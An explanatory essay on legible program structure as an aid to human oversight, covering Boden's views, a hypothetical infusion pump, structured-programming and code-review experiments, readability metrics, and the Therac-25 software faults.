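# Legible software: program structure that lets people find faults and stop them

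## What it means for software to be legible to its overseers

Software is legible when its structure lets a person tell what each part is for and which part produces a given behaviour. Programmers usually want legible code because it is easier to repair. Legibility may also matter for safety. When a program misbehaves, somebody has to notice, work out what to switch off, and switch it off before the damage spreads. All of this is harder for a person who cannot see what the program is doing.

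Margaret Boden, who taught philosophy and psychology at the University of Sussex, likened AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice in her 1977 book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*. The apprentice had learnt enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to stop them flooding the castle. Boden asked whether programmers could write programs in ways that would "tend to keep control in human hands". Luke Muehlhauser quotes the passage in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI.

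In *Social Implications of Intelligent Machines* (1977), an article based on the fifteenth chapter of her book, Boden writes that things will sometimes go wrong, and that programmers who want to know "what needs to be stopped" must prepare for it beforehand. She says their programs should be intelligible and explicit, with comments that explain what each procedure is supposed to do and why. Subroutines should be separable, so that someone can understand or repair one without tinkering with the rest of the program. She illustrates the value of comments with HACKER, a research program that wrote small programs for stacking bricks. HACKER noted the purpose of each line in a first draft and later used the notes to correct its own mistakes. This is decent evidence that a record of purposes helps with repair, but only weak evidence that it helps people make repairs, because HACKER was using its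 own comments.

Boden also saw that her two adjectives can conflict. A program that spells out every instruction to the machine is explicit but almost unreadable, and a program in a high-level language is readable partly because it leaves so much unsaid. Her cautionary example is PLANNER, a language in which the programmer states goals and the system looks for routines whose labels match them. The program is easy to read, but once the programmer's specific advice runs out, PLANNER tries any routine that might work, and nobody can tell from the text which one that will be. Boden imagines a program with the goal of quieting a screaming baby, where one matching routine is to hit the baby. The knowledge that hitting hurts may be inside that routine, so that the program finds it only by running the routine. With CONNIVER, a language that other researchers developed largely in response, a program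 could list the candidate routines and compare them before trying any. Boden adds that the program would still need sensible criteria for what counts as an undesirable effect.

### Reading a program and watching it run

PLANNER illustrates two different ways a person can oversee software. A *reviewer* inspects a program's text before or after it runs, while an *operator* watches a running system and can intervene in it. The term *overseer* covers both roles.

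They look for different things. A *fault* is a defect in a program or its configuration, and a reviewer may find one in code that has never misbehaved. A *failure* is unwanted behaviour of the running system, whether or not anyone knows the cause, and it is what an operator sees. The pair of terms comes from the engineering of dependable systems. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place a third thing between the two: an error, meaning a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault stays dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never reach the outside. So a program can carry a fault for years and behave well every day. (Their own "fault" is wider than a defect in the program. It takes in causes outside the system too.)

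Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, call software illegible when it lacks "a direct correspondence between code and observed behavior". They want it to be clear what has changed while programmers build the software, and which actions have happened while it runs. Where the correspondence holds, a reviewer can predict from the code what the operator will see, and an operator who sees something odd can tell which code to read. PLANNER programs lack this correspondence, even though they are easy to read.

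Two more terms concern the operator. A *trace* is an ordered record of the actions a running system took. A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. Operators act on their mental models, whether or not they are right, because they have nothing else to act on in the moment.

### One pump, written twice

In a hypothetical example, a hospital pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's arm. A door holds the tube in place. The pump may deliver the wrong amount if the door is open, so the motor must never run then.

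The first programmer keeps six yes/no flags: *pumping*, *door open*, *alarm*, *paused*, *dose set* and *dose finished*. Six flags have 2^6 = 64 combinations, and *pumping* and *door open* are both yes in 2^4 = 16 of them. To learn whether the device can pump with the door open, the reviewer has to find every line that sets either flag to yes and work out what the other flags might hold at that point.

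The start button's routine checks the door, and the door routine sets *pumping* to no when the door opens, so both look fine. But the routine for clearing an alarm, many pages later, does not check the door. It sets *alarm* to no and then, unless *paused* is yes, sets *pumping* to yes so that treatment resumes. If an air bubble sets off the alarm and stops the pump, a nurse may open the door to free the bubble and then clear the alarm, expecting the pump to stay still while the door is open. Instead, the motor starts. A reviewer who stopped reading before the alarm routine would have wrongly concluded that the motor cannot run with the door open.

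The second programmer gives the pump four named states, and the pump is always in exactly one of them. The motor runs only in the Pumping state. A table lists the permitted changes between states, and the program rejects any other.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Pumping | the nurse presses start, with a dose set |
| Stopped | Door open | the door opens |
| Pumping | Stopped | the nurse presses stop, or the dose ends |
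| Pumping | Alarm | a sensor detects air or a blockage |
| Pumping | Door open | the door opens |
| Alarm | Stopped | the nurse clears the alarm |
| Alarm | Door open | the door opens |
| Door open | Stopped | the door closes |

A reader can check in a minute whether the pump can run with the door open. The reader looks for Pumping in the middle column and finds it once, in a row that starts from Stopped. The pump leaves Stopped whenever the door opens and returns only when the door closes, so it cannot run with the door open.

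The table keeps the motor off while the door is open only if certain conditions hold. The door sensor has to work, and the rest of the program has to follow the table. The pump also has to start in the right state, which is easy to miss. If it powers up in Stopped while the door is open, the first press of the start button runs the motor. The programmer should have it power up in Door open and leave that state only when the sensor reports a closed door. There are only a few such conditions to check, and reading the table suggests most of them. A careful manufacturer would also add an *interlock*, a mechanism that blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, such as a switch in the door frame that cuts power to the motor whatever the software is doing.

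The second pump's code may seem obviously easier to read, but only experiments can show whether people find more faults in code like it. In these experiments, researchers typically insert a defect on purpose, called a *seeded fault*, and see whether participants find it.

The second pump is easier to read, but that does not make it right. According to its table, if a nurse opens and shuts the door during an alarm, the pump ends up in Stopped, with the alarm off and perhaps the air bubble still in the tube. A hospital might find that unacceptable. A single added check would make the first pump obey the door rule perfectly, but it would be as hard to read as before. The table lets a reviewer who knows hospitals see the questionable decision and object to it. She needs that knowledge because comparing the code with the specification cannot reveal a flaw in the specification itself. Avižienis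 and colleagues point out that a system can also fail when its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

Publishing code is also different from making it legible. If the maker of the first pump published all its code, outsiders would still have to work through the same sixteen combinations. The maker of the second pump could keep its table secret, which would leave the software legible only to the maker's own staff.

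Legible structure is different from an explanation given after the event. Boden thought well of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases and, on request, gave reasons for its advice at several levels of detail. A doctor who disagreed with one of the reasons could rationally reject the advice. Boden took MYCIN's ability to give reasons to imply that it had some knowledge of its own reasoning and goals. An explanation that isn't connected to the program's reasoning is much less useful. If a pump's screen shows "stopped for safety", the words may come from a routine that prints them at every stop. A trace, which records the steps the program took, is more reliable, but the reader still has to work out the cause.

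### Noticing, identifying and stopping

Boden moves quickly from knowing what is going on to knowing what to stop, but legible structure keeps a failure from doing harm only if someone notices the failure, identifies what to stop, and stops it in time. Structure could help at each step. A trace in familiar terms makes odd behaviour easier to spot. A direct correspondence between code and behaviour makes the faulty part quicker to find. And if the parts are properly separate, an operator can *halt* one of them (to halt is to stop a system or the misbehaving part of it).

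All three steps have to succeed, however, and this has an awkward consequence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that overseers notice a failure 90% of the time. Having noticed it, they identify what to stop 90% of the time. Having identified it, they stop it in time only 10% of the time, because the harm takes seconds. Then the chance that they prevent the harm is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081,

or about 8%. Now let someone rewrite the program so well that identification never fails. The chance rises to 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.09. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a large improvement in readability may buy almost nothing if nobody can reach the switch.

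Locating and stopping a fault is easier for a reviewer who reads the program before anyone runs it. When she finds a fault in the text, she also knows where it is, and she can stop it by delaying the release. Her difficulty is finding the fault, because it is dormant and no misbehaviour points to it.

Operators can sometimes stop a fault without diagnosing it. A nurse who sees a pump's motor turning behind an open door can clamp the tube without knowing that the alarm routine is missing a check. Suppose an operator has a 0.9 chance of noticing a fault, a 0.1 chance of then diagnosing it, and a 0.9 chance of then stopping it. The overall chance of stopping the fault is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. If the operator can halt the system without a diagnosis, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a system that people find hard to understand, a good stop button may be more useful than any amount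 of rewriting.

Halting a system before diagnosing the fault works only if there is a *safe state*, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm, and if that state can be reached without relying on the faulty part. A stop button that merely sets *pumping* to no is little use against a routine that keeps setting it back to yes, whereas the clamp works whatever that routine does. Whether a state is safe also depends on the surroundings. A patient can probably spare a vitamin drip for an hour, but halting everything may do harm when the drug is holding up the patient's blood pressure. Diagnosis is useful in such cases because an operator who knows which part is misbehaving can halt that part and leave the rest running. Authority matters too. Avižienis and colleagues define a service shutdown as an intentional halt by an *authorized* entity, and a nurse who has the button but not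 the authority may hesitate too long. Afterwards somebody still has to find the fault, or the failure will return when the pump is restarted.

### Transparency as a way of checking

Legible structure helps people decide whether to trust a system in the first place, as well as catch misbehaviour. MIRI's post summarises what Muehlhauser calls a common view (he does not call it a consensus). Black-box testing, in which testers supply inputs and look at outputs without examining what happens between, can provide some confidence that a system will behave as intended. If people can also inspect the inside, they have more ways to check. Unfortunately, many of the most useful AI methods, including neural networks, are among the least transparent, and the more transparent logic-based methods are used less.

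Quicksort, a common method of sorting a list, shows how legible structure helps people find faults. The program picks one item, splits the others into those below it and those above it, and repeats this on each part. If it always picks the first item, a list that is already in order makes it very slow, because each split removes only one item. Sorting 1,000 items then takes 499,500 comparisons, against about 11,000 on average for a shuffled list. A tester who tries a million shuffled lists of that length will almost certainly never encounter a sorted one, but a reviewer who sees how the program picks its item can work out the problem by hand.

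The strongest of the further methods is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a formal specification. MIRI quotes Fox's 1993 warning that the guarantee from such a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of actual use. Engineers also tend to apply such methods to only a small part of a system, about a tenth of it in the well-known industrial project CICS. Boden wrote that nobody can prove that a program performs its required functions and no others unless the program is small, so a system that must be secure against tampering has to rest on individually proved modules.

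Muehlhauser himself is unsure how well a method's transparency holds up as systems get larger, and how much transparency depends on the system and how much on the interface people use to inspect it. For example, the pump's table would be less useful to a nurse if she could see it only by opening the source code.

One might still object that transparency is a means to a system that does no harm, and that people who pursue it can forget that goal. A team can spend a year making every module of a large program readable and understand no better what the modules do together. They might have used that year to build an interlock, separate checks on each layer, or a design whose results are easy to verify, as it is much easier to check that a list is in order than to sort it. Readable code may even mislead. A reviewer who reads the comment "door already checked" may skip the test that would have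 shown otherwise, which counts against the generous commenting that Boden recommended.

A fairly simple remedy for the worry about comments is to have some testers work without ever seeing the code. The worry about forgotten goals is harder to address, because people can see that a program is tidy but can't see accidents that didn't happen. Defenders of legible structure therefore need to show cases in which something went wrong and the structure helped someone notice it, find what to stop, and stop it in time.

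## Experiments on program structure and finding bugs

Experimenters who plant a fault in a program know where it is, so they can give people the program in two forms and see which form helps them find it. Researchers have run such experiments on ordinary code since the 1970s. Few measured what matters most to an overseer, so it helps to distinguish what they did measure.

Some studies ask people which version of a program they prefer. Others test comprehension, for example by having people predict what a program will print. Others time how long people take to find a fault, and a few record what share of the seeded faults people find. Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on another. A programmer can like a tidy layout that doesn't make her more accurate. She can also understand every routine in the first pump without noticing that one lacks a door check. For a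 reviewer deciding whether to release the pump, the share of faults she finds matters more than how quickly she finds them. Speed becomes more important once the software is misbehaving and someone has to work out which part to stop.

### The case against the jump

The belief that structure matters is older than the experiments. Early programs relied heavily on the *go to* statement, or jump, which tells the machine to carry on from some other line. In 1968 Dijkstra, in *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, argued that high-level languages should abolish it. (The journal that published his text gave it the more famous title "Go To Statement Considered Harmful".)

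Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist at Eindhoven, observed that programmers write a text but care about what happens when a machine runs it. He argued that people are fairly good at grasping static relations and fairly bad at picturing a process that unfolds in time, so programmers should make the correspondence between the text and the run as trivial as they can. Meng and Jackson asked for much the same thing in 2025.

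Dijkstra makes the idea precise with a thought experiment. Suppose someone stops a running program after an arbitrary step and wants to record enough for a colleague to run it again to exactly the same point. If the program is a plain list of instructions, she only needs to record one position in the text. This is still enough if the program also contains choices between alternatives ("if the door is open do this, otherwise do that"). If the program calls procedures, which are named routines that other parts can use, she needs a list of positions, one for each call in progress. If it contains loops, she also has to note which repetition each loop had reached. These coordinates exist whether or not the programmer thinks about them, and they all refer to places that a reader can point to on the page.

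A reader needs such coordinates because the value of a variable means something only relative to how far the run has got. Dijkstra's example is a program that counts people as they enter an empty room. Between the moment someone walks in and the moment the program adds one to *n*, the value of *n* is one less than the number of people in the room. Here is a version of that program, with a limit of fifty people, written with jumps:

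```
10  n = 0
20  if n = 50 go to 70
30  wait for someone at the door
40  let them in
50  n = n + 1
60  go to 20
70  lock the door
```

And here it is with a structured loop:

```
n = 0
while n < 50:
    wait for someone at the door
    let them in
    n = n + 1
lock the door
```

The two versions do the same thing, and neither is hard to read at this length. In the structured version, a reader can say exactly what *n* means at each point. On the *k*th pass through the loop, just after someone has come in, the room holds *k* people and *n* is *k* − 1. The reader can work this out from the loop alone, because the program can enter the loop only through its top line.

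Suppose that a routine for latecomers, two hundred lines further down, ends with "go to 50". The program will then sometimes add one to *n* without first running line 40, and nothing in lines 10 to 70 shows this. To be sure what *n* means, the reader has to search the whole program for jumps into the middle of the loop. She can still identify a point in the run by the number of steps since the program started, but knowing that the program is at step 4,812 doesn't help her work out whether *n* is one too low.

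The reasoning seems sound, but Dijkstra's only evidence is his own observation, which he did not measure, that programmers tend to be worse the more go to statements they use. His argument also covers less than its fame suggests. The first pump's program could have no jumps and still have six flags that any routine can set, and those flags are what hide the missing door check.

Dijkstra himself warned against treating the absence of jumps as the goal. Jacopini seemed to have proved that any program can be written without them, but Dijkstra advised against translating programs mechanically into jumpless form, because the result would probably be no clearer. A mechanical translation typically replaces jumps with flags, which are extra variables that store where the program would have jumped and are tested later.

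His ideas grew into *structured programming*, which builds programs from nested blocks, each with one way in and one way out. Much of the early support for it came from experience on projects. Tausworthe's monograph for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *Standardized Development of Computer Software* (1976), cites industry data in which standards like his improved overall productivity by more than 50%. It also describes experienced programmers who rebelled against the rules and later helped to enforce them. This evidence favours the method, but it concerns productivity and programmers' preferences, and does not show that reviewers found more faults.

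### Jumps and nesting in the laboratory

Sime, Green and Guest were among the first to test the question in a controlled experiment. They asked inexperienced programmers to write programs that cooked food for a mechanical hare. A typical instruction specified how to prepare everything that was juicy, not hard and not tall. If the program prepared the food wrongly, the hare made a noise. Participants wrote five programs in one of two tiny languages, one that expressed choices with jumps and one that nested choices inside each other. Six weeks later, they solved the same problems in the other language.

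Vessey and Weber (1982), in *Conditional Statements and Program Coding*, summarise the results. With jumps, significantly more people failed to finish in time, and people took longer and made more mistakes in logic. (A mistake in logic gives a program that runs but does the wrong thing, whereas a mistake in grammar breaks the rules of the language.)

In a second experiment, complete beginners used jumps or one of two kinds of nesting. The first kind marks the limits of each block with the words "begin" and "end", as many real languages did:

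```
if door closed then
    begin run motor end
else
    begin sound alarm end
```

The other kind repeats the condition wherever it applies:

```
if door closed
    run motor
not door closed
    sound alarm
end door closed
```

The ranking now depended on what the experimenters measured.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing all problems in time | jumps | repeated condition | begin–end |
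| Fewest mistakes in logic | repeated condition | begin–end | jumps |
| Fewest mistakes in grammar | repeated condition | jumps | begin–end |
| Problems right at the first attempt | jumps | repeated condition | begin–end |
| Speed of removing mistakes | repeated condition | jumps | begin–end |

Some of these differences, including all of those in the top row, were not statistically significant. But in the bottom row, which is the closest to fault-finding, nesting that repeated its conditions came first and ordinary begin–end nesting came last, which suggests that nesting alone is not enough.

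Sime, Green and Guest explained the pattern by distinguishing two things that people do with a program. They sometimes trace it forwards to find out what it will do under given conditions, and sometimes work backwards from an action to find the conditions that lead to it. Nesting and indentation help with tracing because they show the order of events. Repeating the condition helps with working backwards because the reader does not have to search for the "if" that belongs to each "else".

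The pump's reviewer has to work backwards from an action to its conditions when she asks what could make the motor run. Green tested this task separately from working forwards in *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers* (1977). Given a set of conditions, professionals named the resulting action slightly faster with either kind of nesting (begin–end or repeated conditions) than with jumps. Given an action, they worked out its conditions 15% faster with repeated conditions than with jumps, and 7% faster than with begin–end nesting.

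This gain is small but believable. No participant was significantly faster with jumps than with repeated conditions, even though the repeated-condition notation was new to all of them. But the programs were small and the choices simple. A programmer who has to repeat a three-line condition may well make a mistake in one of the copies. Green also tested only comprehension, by timing people's answers to questions about a program, and did not ask them to find a fault in it.

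*Modern Coding Practices and Programmer Performance* (Sheppard, Curtis and colleagues, 1979) reports three experiments under conditions closer to those of real work. Professional programmers had to understand, modify or debug programs, and each worked on several versions. They were more efficient with structured code.

By then some researchers considered the question settled. Shneiderman concluded that the choice of control structures makes a significant difference to performance, and said the evidence supported an anecdote that bugs increase with the square of the number of go to statements. Sheil replied that "the evidence suggests only that deliberately chaotic control structure degrades performance". This is a serious objection, because an experimenter who wants a clear result has reason to make the bad version very bad. If nobody writes programs that bad, the result is weak evidence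 about the programs people do write.

### What Vessey and Weber objected to

Vessey and Weber believed intuitively that nesting was better, but thought the hare experiments had not separated its effect from those of other factors. Nobody seems to have taught the beginners how to put their tests in a sensible order, so one language might have done better because it made up for the missing training. The jump language was unusually poor, since it lacked the unconditional jump that real languages of that kind had, and the experimenters indented only the nested programs.

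Their own experiment separated these factors. They gave student volunteers a finished design, written as a table of conditions and actions, and taught them a fixed method for turning it into code. Each student learnt one of four notations, indented or not, did seven practice exercises and then coded three tables. This time the jump language included an unconditional jump.

Most of the advantage of nesting disappeared in Vessey and Weber's experiment, which found little evidence that nested languages were better than jumps for turning a design into code. Indentation made students faster with begin–end nesting but slower with jumps, partly because they could not decide how far to indent the second jump. Vessey and Weber admit that they had fewer than sixty volunteers across eight groups and that the students' timetables prevented proper random assignment. With only seven or eight students in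 a group, the absence of a clear difference is weak evidence that none exists.

Vessey and Weber told the students not to check their work because they wanted a clean measure of coding time. This removed the activity in which legible structure should help. They reasonably concluded that the argument for nesting must rest on debugging and modification. They found Green's evidence on this compelling, but wanted someone to repeat his experiments with the fairer jump language.

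In 1984 Vessey and Weber reviewed the field more widely in *Research on Structured Programming*. They wrote that academics and practitioners had accepted structured programming, but that researchers had done relatively few formal studies of it and the evidence was generally weak. The profession had adopted the method because the argument for it was good, without finding out how large the benefit was or which tasks it helped with. Weak evidence does not mean that structured programming fails, and few people would want to go back to writing programs with jumps.

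A later laboratory study, *Structured tools and conditional logic*, separated the task of identifying the conditions for each action from the task of putting them in order as code. It compared three ways of setting out a decision. Decision trees worked best for identifying the conditions, followed by structured English and then decision tables. This is a reason not to assume that the pump's table is the best format, although the participants were designing programs, not looking for faults in them.

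Differences between people are another reason why the early results are hard to interpret. In *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (2019), a post on his blog Shape of Code, the software researcher Derek Jones says he had long told people that no experiment had found a technique or tool with a larger effect than the difference between participants. Practice usually has the second-largest effect, and the technique has the smallest. Suppose one programmer finds a fault in 10 minutes and another in 30, and a better notation saves each of them 15%. If the fast programmer gets the old notation and the slow one gets the new, their times are 10 minutes and 25.5 minutes, and the better notation looks much worse. Large groups reduce this problem, as does having each person work with both notations.

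Jones wrote the post because he had found an apparent exception, a large difference between modular and monolithic programs. This would support Boden's advice to keep subroutines separable. One exception is weak evidence, but it fits the pump example, where the trouble came from facts scattered over many pages rather than from the wording of any single line.

### Names, small traps and deliberate obscurity

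Later experiments fixed several of the weaknesses that Vessey and Weber had criticized. For *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt recruited 72 professional developers who worked in C#, a language in everyday commercial use. The developers looked for defects in short pieces of code whose variables were named with single letters, abbreviations or whole words. Each developer saw all three styles, so the experiment could compare the same person's speed across them. Developers were 19% faster on average with whole words, but they were not significantly faster with abbreviations than with single letters.

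This is some of the most direct evidence that legible code speeds up fault-finding, and it concerns names, which Dijkstra's argument leaves out. But the developers knew they were looking for a defect, and the code was short. A reviewer may have forty files to read and not know whether any of them contains a defect.

Gopstein and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*, studied much smaller features. They collected tiny patterns that they suspected of misleading readers and called them atoms of confusion. One example is `b = a++` in the language C, which gives *b* the old value of *a* and then adds one to *a*. A hurried reader may think the two end up equal. In an experiment with 73 participants, people misjudged what code did significantly more often when it contained such patterns than when equivalent code spelled the steps out. A second experiment, with 43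 participants, tested the effect of removing the patterns from larger confusing programs.

The outcome measured here is comprehension, which matters for finding faults because a reviewer who misreads a line will compare the wrong behaviour with the specification. She may then pass a faulty line or object to a correct one. Structured programming does not remove these traps, since a perfectly nested program can still contain many of them.

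If legibility helps people understand a program, deliberately obscuring the code should make it harder to understand. Companies do this to protect their software from tampering, and Ceccato and colleagues (2014) tested how well it works in *A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*. In five experiments, students from four universities tried to understand or attack two Java applications, in plain or obscured form. One method of obscuring the code replaced meaningful names with meaningless ones. The other filled the program with branches that never run, using *opaque predicates*, which are conditions whose result the author knows in advance but a reader can't easily work out.

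Renaming did more than opaque predicates to stop the students completing their attacks. Perhaps the students could rule out the false branches by running the program and watching which path it took, but could not recover the original names that way. The result supports the claim that legible programs help people find faults, because making programs harder to read hindered the attackers, at least when they were students working on modest programs. It also suggests that a manufacturer with limited time might do better to improve its names before simplifying its control flow.

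Jones (2018) is more sceptical in *A small taste of what we're up against*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. He says that people readily agree that readability is valuable but find it extremely hard to specify. He adds that the handful of experiments in which students or online workers judged it had produced a couple of small effects and a lot of noise. He thinks people find code easy when it follows the conventions of the code they usually read, so readability comes down to practice.

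Familiarity surely explains part of what people call readable, but it can't easily explain Green's result. The professionals he tested had never seen the repeated-condition notation before, yet they were faster with it than with notations of a familiar kind. Practice alone also doesn't explain why people misread `b = a++`, which C programmers see all the time. Still, Jones's point is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people what looks readable to them.

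### Readability scores

In 2010, Buse and Weimer built a well-known tool that scores the readability of code. *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics* (Holst and Dobslaw, 2021) reports that Buse and Weimer had 120 people rate 100 short snippets from 1 to 5, then fitted a statistical model that predicts the ratings from 25 features of the text, such as line length and the number of names and brackets. Snippets with lower scores tended to contain more of the defects that an automatic checking tool reports.

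That correlation is quite weak evidence that readable code has fewer faults. The ratings record what people thought of the snippets, and nobody tested whether the raters understood them or could find a fault in them. The warnings came from a program that looks for suspicious patterns, so some may concern harmless code. The program will also miss any fault that depends on what the software is for, such as a way of treating air bubbles in the pump that a hospital might object to. And since both numbers come from the same text, they may move together simply because long, crowded lines lower the readability score and give the checking tool more to flag.

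The scores can also fail to reflect improvements. Holst and Dobslaw rewrote parts of an open-source project in a style that students had found easier to understand in an earlier experiment. Two state-of-the-art scores rated the rewritten code as less readable, even though its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the possible paths through it, fell, which should be an improvement. They also report that researchers compared code before and after programmers tried to make it more readable, and found that the scores did not adequately capture the change and sometimes fell.

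Dantas, Rocha and Maia (2023), in *How do Developers Improve Code Readability*, did a similar check on SonarQube, a widely used tool that applies several hundred rules to Java code. They collected 370 changes that developers had described as readability improvements and a colleague had accepted. SonarQube detected 26 of them, or 7%. They also cite a study that tried 121 metrics and found that none correlated with how well people understood the code.

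The readability scores were meant to predict human judgement, so their failure to match what developers describe as improvements counts against them. This holds even though the developers may be wrong about what counts as an improvement, since their descriptions are preferences too. An overseer who learns that a program's readability score has doubled still knows almost nothing about whether she will find the next fault.

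### The order of the files

Even when code is well structured and reviewers are careful, factors unrelated to the program can decide whether anyone finds a fault. Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked whether this order affects which faults reviewers find.

The researchers first examined 219,476 proposed changes to 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top of the list shown to reviewers received more comments than files further down, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the number of lines added. That alone doesn't show that reviewers miss faults lower down, because a file's name, which determines its position, might also be related to whether it needs comments.

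The researchers ran an experiment with 106 developers. Each reviewed a change of five files, all between 44 and 63 lines long, without being told that two of them contained seeded faults. One fault was in the first file and the other in the last. In one of the two conditions, the researchers swapped these two files and renamed them so that the order still looked alphabetical.

In one file, a comment said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels above 2. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding this fault when the file came last than when it came first. For example, if half of the reviewers would find the fault when the file came first, the odds would be 1 to 1. Odds 64% lower would be 0.36 to 1, so about 26% (0.36/1.36) would find it when the file came last.

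The other fault was a missing "break", an instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program worked out the shipping cost for the United Kingdom and then also applied the rule for all other countries, which doubled the result. The researchers detected no effect of the file's position on whether reviewers found this fault, and they don't know why the results for the two faults differed. A missing "break" is a well-known mistake with a recognisable pattern, so even a tired reviewer may spot it, but she can find the discount fault only by comparing the code with the comment.

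The discount fault shows both the value and the limits of Boden's advice on comments. Without the comment, nobody could have known from that file that level 2 should get a discount, so the fault would not have been visible. The comment made the contradiction visible within a few lines, but whether a reviewer noticed it still depended on whether it appeared at the start or the end of the review. Participants also had the first file on screen for a significantly different length of time from the last, so attention probably played a part.

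Working memory is another candidate. Fregnan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Baum and others, in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects spread over several places in the code. The link was weak for other kinds of defect. If this is right, structure should help most with faults like the one in the first pump, where a reviewer has to remember what the door routine does while she reads the alarm routine many pages later. Putting the relevant facts in one table means she doesn't have to remember them. The experiments on names and notations mostly used code too short to test this, so they may understate how much good structure can help in a large program.

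The ordering effect is much easier to deal with than a badly structured program. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most problematic files first, or that authors could tell the reviewer where to start. Both remedies require someone to guess where the faults are likely to be. Adding a second reviewer who starts from the bottom of the list would avoid the guesswork.

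## The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Unlike the faults in the experiments, those in its software were dangerous, and nobody knew about them. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. For the code, it relies largely on the manufacturer's description and notes that this leaves some questions unanswered.

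Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25 and installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. If the machine fired at that strength without the filter, the patient received a huge dose.

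A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The electron position held magnets that spread the beam to a safe concentration. The X-ray position held the target and the filter. A third position, called field light, held a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would land. The machine was never supposed to fire with the turntable in this position. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

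A normal single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people exposed.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | one or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November |
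| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | unknown, but lower | skin ulcer and dead tissue, repaired by surgery |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | about 25,000, from a later re-creation | died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | died in April of complications, already terminally ill |

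Investigators traced the two Tyler accidents to one software fault and the second Yakima accident to another. Nobody knows for certain what caused the other three accidents.

### The timing fault

One programmer wrote the software over several years in assembly language, where each line is roughly a single instruction to the machine. Several tasks ran side by side and communicated through shared variables, which more than one task could read or change. This can produce a *race condition*, in which the outcome depends on which task acts first.

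Before the overdose at Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return until she was back at the bottom line of the screen.

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the keyboard task recorded that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
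3. Within those eight seconds, the operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom line. A separate task read the new mode and put the turntable in the electron position.
4. The data-entry routine missed the change, saw that data entry was complete, and let the treatment proceed.

The screen now showed an electron treatment and the turntable was set for one, but the beam still had its X-ray settings. The software seems not to have checked that the turntable and beam settings matched.

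The routine was supposed to watch for changes while it set the magnets. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
raise the flag
for each magnet:
    set the magnet
    until the magnet has settled:
        if the flag is up and the mode has changed:
            stop and start again
    lower the flag
```

The last line is indented one step too far. The program lowers the flag after setting the first magnet and then ignores any change the operator makes while it sets the others. AECL corrected this by lowering the flag only after the last magnet was set. The company also had to repair step 1, because the program recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom line but not whether it was still there.

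The mistake is fairly easy to see in seven lines of near-English. In the original code, one routine set the flag and another cleared it, so a reviewer had to read the two together and realise that an operator might edit the prescription halfway through. More legible code would probably have improved the reviewer's chances of finding the mistake, but nobody tested by how much.

### The counter that returned to zero

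In January 1987, the operator at Yakima had put the turntable in the field-light position to check that his patient was lined up. He then had to give a "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into position for treatment. While the program waited, it ran a routine called Set-Up Test several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable, Class3. Another task checked the turntable's position unless Class3 was zero.

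Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero. On every 256th pass, therefore, Class3 was zero and the program did not check the turntable. The operator gave his command during one of these passes, and the machine fired at full energy with the turntable still in the field-light position.

If operators give the command at random moments, each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of meeting the fault, or about 0.4%. A tester who tries it 30 times has a chance of

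1 − (255/256)^30 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%, of ever seeing the failure. After 178 attempts the chance passes 50%. The real timing was surely not perfectly random, but the arithmetic suggests how the fault could escape testing and still turn up in a busy clinic. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

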